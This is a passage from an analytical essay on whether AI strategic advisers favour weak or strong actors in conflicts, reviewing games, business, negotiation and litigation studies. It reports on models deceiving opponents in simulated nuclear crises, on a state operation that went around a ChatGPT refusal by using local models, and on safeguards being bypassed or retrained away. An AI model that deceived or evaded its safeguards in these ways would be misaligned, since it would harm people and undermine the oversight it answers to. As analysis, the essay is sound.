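In all three cases, late adopters often copied the part of a method that was easiest to see. Guevara took a small band of fighters to Bolivia without first doing the years of political work that Mao thought essential. Many protest movements copied the crowded squares of earlier revolutions but had no unions or churches behind them. Small parties built websites that few people visited.

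A book can warn against such mistakes, as Guevara's did, but the reader has to notice that the warning applies. An AI adviser can ask who owns the land, what language people speak and whether the local party has agreed to help. Participants in the workshop that Chenoweth describes hoped that AI systems could draw on a library of past campaigns to suggest several options for a particular country, but they also saw a risk of generic answers. Chenoweth and colleagues report that participants at a second workshop a year later warned that even a well-trained model may lack information about the local circumstances on which a plan depends, and that activists who rely on it could be risking their lives.

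Plans that better fit a group's circumstances should help weak actors more than strong ones, because a poor plan is more likely to destroy a small movement than a government. Tailored advice might also discourage the weakest campaigns from starting. That would save lives and raise the success rate, though it wouldn't produce any more victories.

The same adviser could also help governments respond sooner, so a tactic that once worked for a decade might work for only a year or two. Nonviolent movements did best while many rulers still underestimated them, and the authoritarian methods that Chenoweth described took about 15 years to become standard. Chenoweth and colleagues note that governments may already be using AI to rehearse their responses to protest.

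For a rough estimate of the possible loss, suppose that a new method succeeds 65% of the time until governments adapt and 34% of the time afterwards. If adapting takes 15 years, the average success rate over 30 years is about 50%. If it takes 3 years, the average is 37%. Better-fitting plans would have to add about 12 percentage points throughout the 30 years to make up for the faster adaptation. This assumes that learning by governments caused the whole decline. If it caused half, the plans would have to add about 6 points.

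Movements that depend on a novel tactic would lose the most. The loss would be smaller where governments do not act on what they know, as in Bangladesh, or where knowing about a method does not help the opponent stop it, as with the Montgomery bus boycott.

Tailored advice also lacks the common vocabulary and rough plan that Sharp's books gave activists, even those who had never met. If every group asks its own adviser, each may get a better local plan, but the plans may not fit together. A movement could avoid this by agreeing on a common strategy before its groups ask for local advice, though mistrust can prevent such an agreement, as activists in Belarus found.

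## Experiments with AI advice: who gains more

How much weak actors gain from tailored advice depends on whether they can tell good suggestions from bad ones and act on the good ones. Researchers have begun to test who can do this by giving the same AI to people of different ability in board games, small businesses, negotiations and university courses. None of these settings is much like a war or an uprising. Many of the studies also measure only how much each person improves, but a weaker side can still lose if its rival improves as much.

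### Novices and veterans at Diplomacy

The closest test so far used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once, so they need allies as well as a good plan. In 2022 Meta introduced CICERO, an AI system that plays the game and talks to other players in ordinary English. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned it into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024). It showed a human player the moves and messages it would have chosen in that player's position, and updated them whenever the player sent a message.

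The study covered twelve games and 41 people, with two to five people in each game and CICERO among their opponents. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments, and the novices came from university board game clubs and had never played Diplomacy. Every turn, the researchers randomly gave each player no advice, suggested messages, suggested moves, or both. They then used a regression to estimate the separate effects of several factors on the points each player gained or lost that turn. These factors included the player's experience, the type of advice, which power the player commanded and how far the game had gone.

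Players did best when they received both suggested moves and suggested messages. They did slightly better than average with suggested moves alone, and worse than average with suggested messages alone or no advice. Novices who received both kinds of advice performed about as well as veterans. In five games with such novices, only one player lost everything before the end, compared with the usual three or four. In the other four games, the novices finished with more territory than they started with.

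Each turn without advice lowered a player's score by only about 0.05 points. The average player took 26 turns, so going without advice for a whole game would lower the score by a little over one point. A player needs 18 of the board's 34 points to win.

Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves, while veterans accepted only 6.4%. Both groups accepted few of the suggested messages (6.3% for novices and 3.4% for veterans). Some veterans said the advice often matched what they already had in mind, so they may not have thought the moves were bad. Gu and colleagues also thought reading a suggestion could help a player who did not follow it.

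These acceptance rates suggest that novices gained more, but the regression does not show it. The factors the researchers list include experience and advice but not their interaction, so the regression estimates a single effect of advice for everyone. Under that assumption, a novice with advice can match a veteran without it, but if both have advice, the veteran is as far ahead as when neither does.

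This should also be treated as an early result because only five games had fully advised novices. The advice changed from turn to turn, so a good plan from one turn could still help a player in the next, which would hide some of the benefit. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and powers that start out roughly equal, so the weaker players lacked only skill, and a veteran's judgement could give them everything they needed to win. A rebel army may have too few soldiers to win even with a brilliant plan.

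The adviser was also worse at advising on alliances than on moves. It sometimes recommended attacking a power the player was trying to cooperate with. In one game, the player commanding Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. The adviser suggested making excuses to Russia. The player ignored this advice, asked Turkey for support and kept the city. Weak actors often depend on allies, so an adviser with this fault would serve them badly.

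### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found that AI advice helped stronger businesses but hurt weaker ones. They recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI business assistant questions over WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and was instructed to give practical advice suited to Kenya. The other half received a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The researchers tracked revenue and profit for two months.

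On average, the assistant made no measurable difference. But businesses that had performed above the median before the experiment improved by about 15%, while those below it did about 8% worse. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the final version of the study, published in *Management Science*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and reports that stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%". The caution about the gain is sensible because, in the 2024 version, the margin of error for stronger businesses ran from a slight loss to a large gain, while the whole range for weaker businesses was below zero.

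Owners of strong and weak businesses asked the assistant similar questions. A program trained to tell from an owner's questions whether the business was strong or weak did no better than guessing. The assistant's answers were similar too, but the two groups used different suggestions from the roughly two dozen that the average owner received. Weaker businesses tended to cut prices or buy advertising. About 39% of weaker businesses without the assistant mentioned doing so, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. Stronger businesses picked more specific ideas. One owner found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

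*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to judgement, meaning the ability to pick the advice that fits one's own business. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure judgement. A struggling business may also have less money to spend on a promising idea and be less able to survive a failed price cut. The analysis of what owners did with the advice was exploratory and relied on their own descriptions of their changes.

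GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026. A better assistant might have asked about an owner's profit margins before suggesting a discount. But it would still have needed accurate answers, which an owner who keeps poor accounts may be unable to give.

The experiment compared each business with similar ones that had no assistant, so it shows absolute gains and losses. It does not show what happens when rivals on the same street both have one. If two such rivals started with revenues of 200 and 100, and the stronger gained 15% while the weaker lost 10%, as in the final version, they would end with 230 and 90. The weaker one's share of their combined revenue would fall from 33% to 28%. Direct competition could reduce that share further, because the stronger business might respond to a price cut with one of its own.

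### Ready-made answers and open problems

Other experiments on absolute gains have also had mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI improved the work of both more and less educated people. The less educated gained more, which closed about three quarters of the gap between the groups. The rest of the gap remained partly because the more educated used the tool somewhat more effectively.

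*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a study that assigned 318 university students to a course in programming or game theory and gave some of them access to GPT. Students with more prior knowledge, or from higher-ranked universities, tended to benefit more from the AI. Most of this difference disappeared after accounting for how students used it. The better-prepared students were more likely to ask their own questions and challenge the answers.

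Otis and colleagues offer an explanation that fits much of this evidence. On a narrow task, such as drafting a press release, a weak writer can hand in what the AI produces. But running a business is open-ended, so the owner must decide which of the AI's suggestions are worth trying. Similarly, a student has to understand the AI's answer, which the AI cannot do for them.

Strategy in a conflict is an open-ended problem, so advice on it would seem to favour the side with better judgement. But the form of the advice may matter as much as the subject. The Diplomacy adviser offered a complete set of moves for the turn, which a novice could enter unchanged. The Kenyan assistant answered each question with three to five ideas and left the owner to choose. A movement with inexperienced leaders might therefore do better with an adviser that recommends and explains one good plan than with one that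 lists options.

### Negotiations with AI on both sides

Negotiation experiments come closer to symmetric advice, because researchers can give AI to one side or to both. In *When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025), 120 senior executives negotiated the sale of a law library. Those with AI had two and a half hours of training, spent an hour preparing with it, and could consult it once more during a short break. Buyers did 48% better than their counterparts when only the buyer had AI, and sellers did 41% better when only the seller had it. When both had it, their joint gains were 84% higher than in negotiations without AI, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

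The results show how much a side can lose if only its opponent has an adviser. They provide less evidence about underdogs, because executives played both roles and neither role was clearly weaker. The small final difference is to be expected when two similar people use the same tool.

The increase in joint gains matters for real conflicts because many strikes and wars, unlike a game of Diplomacy that only one side can win, end in a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting on. If equal advice helps opponents find such a settlement sooner, a weak actor could benefit without winning more often. But both sides in Rana's experiment wanted a sale, while a government that expects to crush a rebellion may see no reason to negotiate.

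Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave everyone the same AI in a larger experiment. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three, and the chips were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played three games, one with an adviser that suggested what to do, one with a coach that commented on the player's own idea, and one with a delegate that acted on the player's behalf. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

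Groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the adviser or the coach made no measurable difference. Access to the delegate raised that share by about 8 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so the researchers did not randomly assign players to play with or without AI.

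The adviser had little effect although its offers were good. Trades that began with its help created about 20% more value than trades that players in the same games proposed themselves. But players used it for only 55% of their offers, and they changed its suggestion in 29% of those cases, more often making the trade smaller than larger. They paid even less attention to the coach, keeping their original decision on whether to accept an offer 96% of the time after hearing its comments. Players had only a minute for each proposal, and the AI took about ten seconds of that to respond, so they might have listened more with extra time.

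When asked which kind of help they would choose next time, 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% the delegate. Many wanted to stay in control. Political and military leaders will probably want this even more than people trading chips for a small bonus, so experiments in which AI acts alone may overstate how much it would help either side in a real conflict.

In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it to make offers did about as well as those who did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that its better offers improved the game for everyone, although the people who declined it may have been better bargainers. A rival's good adviser can benefit a player in a game that rewards mutually useful trades, but would be much less likely to help in a struggle for control of a capital city.

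Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when everyone has an AI agent but some agents are better. The company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them, with no human involvement once trading began. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The gap was sometimes larger, as with a broken folding bicycle that sold for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

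People with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did on a seven-point scale. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively didn't help either, once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. A person's haggling skill may therefore matter less when an agent negotiates, which would help poor negotiators, but the agent's quality may matter more. In a conflict, a movement with a slightly worse adviser might blame its losses on bad luck.

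### Suing without a lawyer

Court cases test AI help against real opponents, many of them much richer than the person suing. In the United States, people may bring a civil case without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of people doing so in federal court rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found a similar rise. It also ran an AI detector on a sample of complaints, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

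More people are suing without a lawyer, but there is no sign that they win more often. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports Shah and Levy's figures, which show that judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% since. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and fewer than 1% of these litigants won in either period. Cohen-Sasson used writing features to identify complaints that people had probably drafted with AI. These complaints cited more legal authorities than others, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the rest.

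This does not show that AI made anyone's case worse. People with hopeless cases may turn to AI because no lawyer will take them, and AI may persuade some people to sue who would otherwise have dropped the matter. It is also uncertain whether AI caused the rise in lawsuits. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove that it did, and they call their own study descriptive.

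AI could also help weak parties by letting more of them enter a contest, even if each has the same poor chance of success as before. Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 4,152 new cases without a lawyer per quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after. If Shah and Levy's settlement shares apply to those cases, settlements rose from about 830 to about 1,480 a quarter. However, some of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer, and a settlement may be worth very little.

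The opponent's strength also seems to matter. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) studied Reddit posts by people who had used AI for legal help. They described a favourable outcome in 50% of disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 26% where the opponent had one. These outcomes are self-reported, and people who won may be more likely to post. Disputes that involve lawyers may also be harder. But we would expect this difference if AI makes up for only part of what a lawyer provides. A lawyer also gathers evidence, argues in court and knows when to settle, and the opponent's lawyers can use AI too.

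### How good AI is at strategy

Most of these experiments used models that are now old, so they may understate how good AI advice has become. In bargaining, AI now performs at least nearly as well as trained people. *PieArena* (2026) tested language models on business-school negotiation exercises and found that the best of them performed at the level of MBA students.

*LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six situations where one side had more power. People adjusted their offers to the situation and to what they learned about the opponent. The models started from extreme positions and held to fixed targets regardless of their leverage. This may hurt underdogs more than strong negotiators, because an underdog that makes demands it cannot enforce may lose the chance of a modest deal.

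*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. One state had better technology and the other had stronger conventional forces. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them. Claude Sonnet 4 won 67% of its games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 3 Flash won 33%.

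The ranking depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Claude won every open-ended game against the other two models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline. The percentages are rough because there were so few games, but Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline.

Such quirks could give one side better advice even when both consult the same model. A guerrilla movement usually benefits from a long war, while an elected government may need results before the next vote. If a model gives much better advice under one kind of time pressure than another, it could serve only one of them well. This is only a possibility, because Payne tested models as players, not as advisers, and gave both sides the same deadline.

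No model in these games ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. That is a serious fault in an adviser to a weak actor, whose best option is sometimes to seek terms, as it may have been for the Boers in 1900. It would also be a fault in an adviser to a great power stuck in a small war. Payne mentions an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

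Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested and may behave differently. Forecasting is probably already AI's best strategic skill, as *Can AI Do Strategy?* judged. The evidence on how well AI can plan a long conflict against a determined opponent still comes mainly from games, where the rules determine who has won.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments and court studies by who had AI and what the researchers measured.

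| Study | Who had AI | Who gained more | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Players chosen at random each turn | Probably novices | Points in a contest with rivals, some of them advised |
| Otis and colleagues | Half the business owners | Stronger businesses | Each business's own revenue and profit |
| *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* | People with more and less education | Less educated people | Each person's own performance |
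| *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* | Some of the students | Better-prepared students | Each student's own exam score |
| Rana | One negotiator or both | The only side with AI, or both about equally | Each side's gains and their total |
| Zhu and colleagues | All three players | No clear winner | Gains from trade, for each player and the group |
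| Anthropic | Everyone, with better or worse models | People with the better model | Prices agreed with a rival's agent |
| Cohen-Sasson | Some people suing without a lawyer | No sign of more wins | Results against an opponent who may also have had AI |

With AI advice, Diplomacy novices and less educated workers seem to have caught up, while struggling businesses and less prepared students fell further behind. Starting skill alone therefore does not predict who benefits, and the amount of work left to the user explains the pattern better. People with little skill gain most when they can use the AI's answer as it stands, and gain least, or even lose, when they have to choose among many suggestions or adapt them.

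As AI advisers improve, users should need less judgement to benefit from them. The Kenyan assistant hurt weaker businesses because some of its suggestions were wrong for them. If nearly every suggestion had been right, poor judgement would have done them much less harm. The results of open-ended advice may therefore come to look more like those of the Diplomacy study, where inexperienced users gained most. That depends on users telling the adviser enough about their situation and trusting it enough to act on its advice. The experienced Diplomacy players and many of the chip traders did not trust their advisers enough to do so.

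Games largely remove the difficulty of carrying out advice. Any Diplomacy player can order an army into Galicia by typing a line, but a business owner needs money to stock a new product, and someone suing a company needs evidence. Rebels and protesters face much greater obstacles, so experiments with games probably exaggerate how much advice alone would help them.

A result can mean something different when rivals also have advice. An AI that closes three quarters of a performance gap greatly helps a weaker worker who is paid by the piece, but in a contest that only the better performer can win, that person may still lose most of the time. Rana's executives gained a large advantage over opponents without AI, but the advantage disappeared when both sides had AI. The studies in which weaker performers clearly caught up did not make them compete against the stronger ones.

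The Diplomacy study comes nearest to doing so, and it is close to a best case for the underdog. Its weaker players lacked what the adviser supplied, they could easily carry out any plan, and their experienced rivals ignored most of the advice they received. A guerrilla force facing a great power would benefit in the same way only if strategy is what holds it back. It can rarely carry out plans so easily, and its opponent will ignore the advice only as long as the generals trust their own judgment more than the AI's.

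## Why equal access to an adviser does not mean equal use

Even if both sides trust the same AI adviser and follow its advice, one may benefit much more. A government can run thousands of copies at once, give them police files and order officials to carry out the plan. A small opposition movement may have one subscription, know little about its opponent and fear that someone will read its questions. Most such differences favour the stronger side, but a few favour the weaker one.

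### Computing power

Forethought estimated in 2025 that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system better than top human experts. A state could buy or demand a good share of that capacity, more than any movement could get. How much this advantage matters depends on what the copies do.

Extra copies of the adviser soon add little when the task is drafting plans. Suppose an adviser writes many plans, their quality follows a bell curve, and the adviser picks the best. The table shows how far ahead the strong side is, in standard deviations (a measure of spread), if it can always draft a hundred times as many plans as the weak side. A plan one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84% of plans.

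| Weak side's drafts | Strong side's drafts | Strong side's expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 |

On these assumptions, a hundredfold advantage in computing matters less as computing gets cheaper for everyone. The example also assumes that the adviser can recognise the best plan, which is hard in war. If it can't, the extra drafts help even less.

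In routine work, by contrast, a government with a hundred times as many AI agents can read a hundred times as many messages. Unequal computing power therefore probably matters more for surveillance and propaganda than for strategy.

A strong actor also has many other uses for its computers, just as the great powers in Mack's small wars had other uses for their soldiers. If a state has 10,000 times a movement's computing power but uses only 1% of it against that movement, its advantage in that conflict is a hundredfold.

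### Information about the opponent

The same model gives better advice to the side that can tell it more. Governments have tax records, phone data and informers. Movements often understand their adversaries poorly, according to Chenoweth's summary of discussions among activists and researchers at a Harvard workshop in December 2024. Those adversaries may include paramilitaries, cartels and secret donors as well as the government. The participants also expected AI to help authoritarian governments combine the surveillance data they already hold.

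A movement usually knows its own supporters better than the government does, and Yang's work on censored data suggests that repression makes the government's information about them worse. So the government's adviser may have records of who met whom, while the movement's adviser has better information about what those people would risk.

Two sides can get different advice if they ask in different languages. Chenoweth gives the example of the war in Ukraine, which Russian-language websites describe in very different terms from Ukrainian ones. A model that learned from censored text may repeat the bias in that text, and users may not notice unless they compare answers across languages. Some tools also work badly in less common languages, which many weak actors speak.

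### People and money

Posts from a Russian influence network suggest that what AI output achieves depends partly on who uses it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how someone in the network had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, six of which appeared on X from different accounts. The most successful post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the AI's writing, though six posts with different wording are not a proper experiment.

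Money and staff don't guarantee results either. The same publication describes a Chinese operation against critics at home and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One of its campaigns tried to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found that the campaign's hashtag had spread only a little.

### Who can read the questions

An opponent who reads a side's questions to its adviser may learn that side's plan before it acts. In the earlier example based on Arreguín-Toft's win rates, this could cut the weak side's chance of winning from 43.4% to 23.2%.

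A government can run a model on its own computers, but most movements rely on a company's. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 13 requests for the content of users' accounts in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 and disclosed data in 62 cases. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. That is an elevenfold increase in eighteen months, but still a tiny number for such a widely used product. The figures don't show how many requests concerned political activists, and they exclude American national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to report only in broad ranges.

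Legal protection for AI chats varies between companies. Stanford CIS (2026), a centre for internet law, notes that OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives police a chat's content, while xAI's policy is more ambiguous. But police can also get chats by searching a phone. TechSpot reports that AI chats generally lack the confidentiality of conversations with a lawyer or doctor, and that The Washington Post found AI chats cited in 12 public court cases over two years.

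Fear of exposure can make the advice worse even if nobody is watching. Activists who leave out names, places and dates will get more general answers, while officials with a private system can include those details.

Strong actors can be careless too. OpenAI learned about the Chinese operation because someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish the operation's status reports. The company banned the account and published what it had found. A side that controls its own model and makes sure its people use it is therefore better able to keep its secrets.

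### When the adviser refuses

Commercial models refuse some requests. A refusal is a small obstacle for a state with other models and a large staff, but it could be a serious one for a movement with neither. In October 2025, the same Chinese user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The wider operation ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines.

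Refusals can also protect dissidents. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that appeared to support the Chinese government's priorities. They asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a dissident abroad known as "Teacher Li", but the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. There seems to be no public study of how often models refuse to help dissidents themselves, so it is hard to say which side refusals hinder more.

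A rule that looks neutral could seriously hurt dissidents. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law in order to prevent coups. In a country that bans unauthorised protest, a model that applied this rule literally would help the police plan arrests and refuse to help the protesters. Forethought designed its remedies for democracies, which partly answers this objection, but companies also sell the same models in countries with other kinds of government.

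### Access that someone else can cut off

A movement that depends on an online adviser can lose it just when a crisis begins. Access Now (2026), which campaigns against internet shutdowns, counted at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record. UN Geneva (2026) reports that Iran imposed a near-total blackout during protests in January 2026. Shutdowns disrupt businesses, so they hurt the government too, but it can keep its own lines open and continue to consult its adviser while its opponents cannot.

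Foreign governments can also cut off access. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

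The two sides disagreed about the reason. Officials thought someone had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find.

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Mythos 5 came back on June 26 for selected American companies and agencies, and Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later. A dissident group would have far less bargaining power than the EU.

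Everyone could still get AI advice because Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the order was about hacking, not politics. But the order showed that users can lose access to the best models without warning. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government had shown it was willing to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly".

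Domestic opponents may have reason to worry too. Later in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that an administration could secretly give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party. This scenario is hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published its framework for such models.

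### Models that anyone can download

Downloadable models solve several of these problems. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy remotely, no company sees the user's questions, and a small model can keep working on a laptop during a shutdown.

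Downloadable models are only a partial remedy because the strongest models generally stay on their developers' servers, and the best downloadable ones need expensive hardware. A movement that runs a small model on a laptop will get weaker advice than a government with a data centre. Police can also seize the laptop, along with any questions still stored on it.

Whether privacy is worth the loss of quality depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose a plan from the best commercial model succeeds 50% of the time if it stays secret and 25% of the time if the government reads it, while a plan from a weaker private model succeeds 40% of the time. The commercial model is more likely to succeed unless the risk of exposure is above 40%. People who would go to prison if exposed would accept much less risk. The choice becomes easier as downloadable models improve.

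Governments may also restrict future releases of open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any American licensing system for weights should include protections for free speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate such models. New restrictions would not erase the copies people already have, but those copies would gradually fall behind newer models.

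### What activists think of AI advice

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab held two workshops on AI for democracy movements, with 19 participants in December 2024 and 24 in December 2025. Chenoweth reports that participants in the first workshop saw a gap between movements and their opponents that slow adoption of AI might be widening. According to Chenoweth and colleagues, most participants in the second thought that rejecting AI outright would have serious strategic disadvantages. Both groups thought AI was promising for training activists and rehearsing how a regime might respond.

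Nobody measured how far movements lag, and people who attend a workshop on AI are probably more interested in it than most activists. But the attendees' explanations for the lag are plausible. Many activists distrust technology companies, lack technical skills or cannot afford the more capable agents.

Participants at the second workshop agreed that people should remain responsible for strategy and that AI should mainly speed up tasks such as collecting information, drafting and organising outreach. They disagreed about how much AI should contribute to strategic decisions. If movements use AI only for routine work while their opponents also use it for strategy, the movements will have chosen to make less use of it despite having equal access.

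In *Using AI Now to Improve Movements’ Effectiveness*, Freddy Guevara describes a bolder practice. Guevara, a Venezuelan opposition politician who lost his freedom for three years because of his activism, attended both workshops and uses AI almost daily, including for strategy. Before settling on a plan, he asks the model what he is missing, what biases he may have and why the plan could fail. He still makes the final choice, as the workshop's rule requires, but the AI influences the plan much more than it would if it only summarised documents. His account shows that an activist with an ordinary phone can get this kind of help, but not that it improved his plans. He also now works at Harvard, where using AI is safer than it would be for an activist in Caracas.

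One argument in the second workshop's report is out of date. Chenoweth and colleagues called AI's analytic ability "an illusion" because language models only predict text. AI systems have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Payne's models reasoned about what their opponents believed. A model that learns by predicting text can evidently still analyse a problem. The report's other warnings are still sound. A model may lack local facts, it may agree too readily, and it faces no danger if the plan fails.

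AI's lack of ability is no longer a good reason to leave strategy to people, so the case for doing so has to rest on accountability and local knowledge. If AI becomes a better strategist than any human, a movement that refuses its advice will lose more by leaving the decision to people than it does now.

### Where the weak side has an edge

Small groups can adopt a new tool without asking a procurement office. Chenoweth and colleagues mention activists in Belarus who put forward a chatbot as a candidate to protest against limits on the opposition. They also mention the use of AI newscasters, which the police cannot arrest, to report on repression in Venezuela in 2024.

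Strong actors sometimes deprive themselves of good tools. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in June a directive told agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict how officials may use their products. But Chatham House cites reports that the National Security Agency was still using Mythos with help from Anthropic's engineers. Small groups do not always adopt AI faster either, as the workshop participants' strong worries about falling behind suggest. Activists who experiment separately also repeat one another's work, and few of them check whether a tool helps.

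Having fewer legal limits mainly helps armed groups that fight democracies. A rebel group can ignore privacy laws that bind a democracy's police force, but a dictator can ignore such laws too. Peaceful movements depend on public trust, and Chenoweth and colleagues ask whether activists should make deepfakes of their opponents or send legislators fake messages from voters. A movement that used either tactic could lose more support than it gained.

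The best reason to expect an advantage for the weak is that they have more to gain from each extra idea. In the table of drafts, the weak side improves by 2.5 standard deviations going from one plan to 100, while the strong side improves by only 1.3 going from 100 to 10,000. The strong side stays ahead, but its lead falls by almost half. A better plan helps only if the movement can carry it out and keep it secret, so the benefit should be greatest in open societies, where activists can use the best models without much fear.

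### Making use more equal

Forethought proposes sharing strategic AI with several institutions and parties, but their use of it would still be unequal if one party could run far more copies. For AI that does AI research, Forethought says that no small group should have much more powerful capabilities than everyone else, whether through better models or more computing power. Applying the same principle to strategic advice would mean giving opposition parties a share of computing power as well as access to the AI. Where computing power remains concentrated, Forethought would train government systems to serve only their institution's official purpose, not a leader's private or party interests.

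These measures would do little for dissidents under a dictatorship, because the government would never agree to them. The workshops' participants wanted movements to own or control their AI systems as far as possible, and proposed a network of volunteer programmers to help. Owning or controlling the systems would address secrecy and dependence on foreign companies, but movements would still have to find the money for hardware.

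A more ambitious remedy would be AI agents that answer only to their users and do not report to the company or the state. Part of the technology exists. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) describes a WhatsApp mode, launched in May 2026, in which Meta cannot read users' conversations with its AI.

One objection is that such agents would also serve violent groups. OpenAI could expose the Chinese operation only because it could read the user's chats, and a company without that access cannot notice someone planning an attack. Loyalty to the user is also dangerous when the user is powerful. Forethought mainly fears an AI workforce that obeys one leader, and it wants AI systems to alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. An agent that reports coup plots cannot keep every secret, and it might struggle to distinguish a coup from an uprising against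 a dictator.

Forethought thinks that sharing strategic skill widely is unlikely to have catastrophic consequences. Kenney's work partly supports this, since the militants he studied often lacked practical skill, which advice alone would not give them. But a violent group with money and experienced fighters could still benefit from a better plan.

Sharing one skill without the others is also difficult, because the same model may be good at both politics and hacking. Anthropic tried to separate them by giving the public Fable, with stronger safeguards, and limiting Mythos to trusted partners. It also said that making safeguards impossible to bypass does not appear feasible today. Users can remove a downloadable model's safeguards by retraining it. Private advice on political strategy therefore looks worth the risk only when the model can provide little dangerous knowledge, and the most capable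 general models are the least likely to meet that condition.
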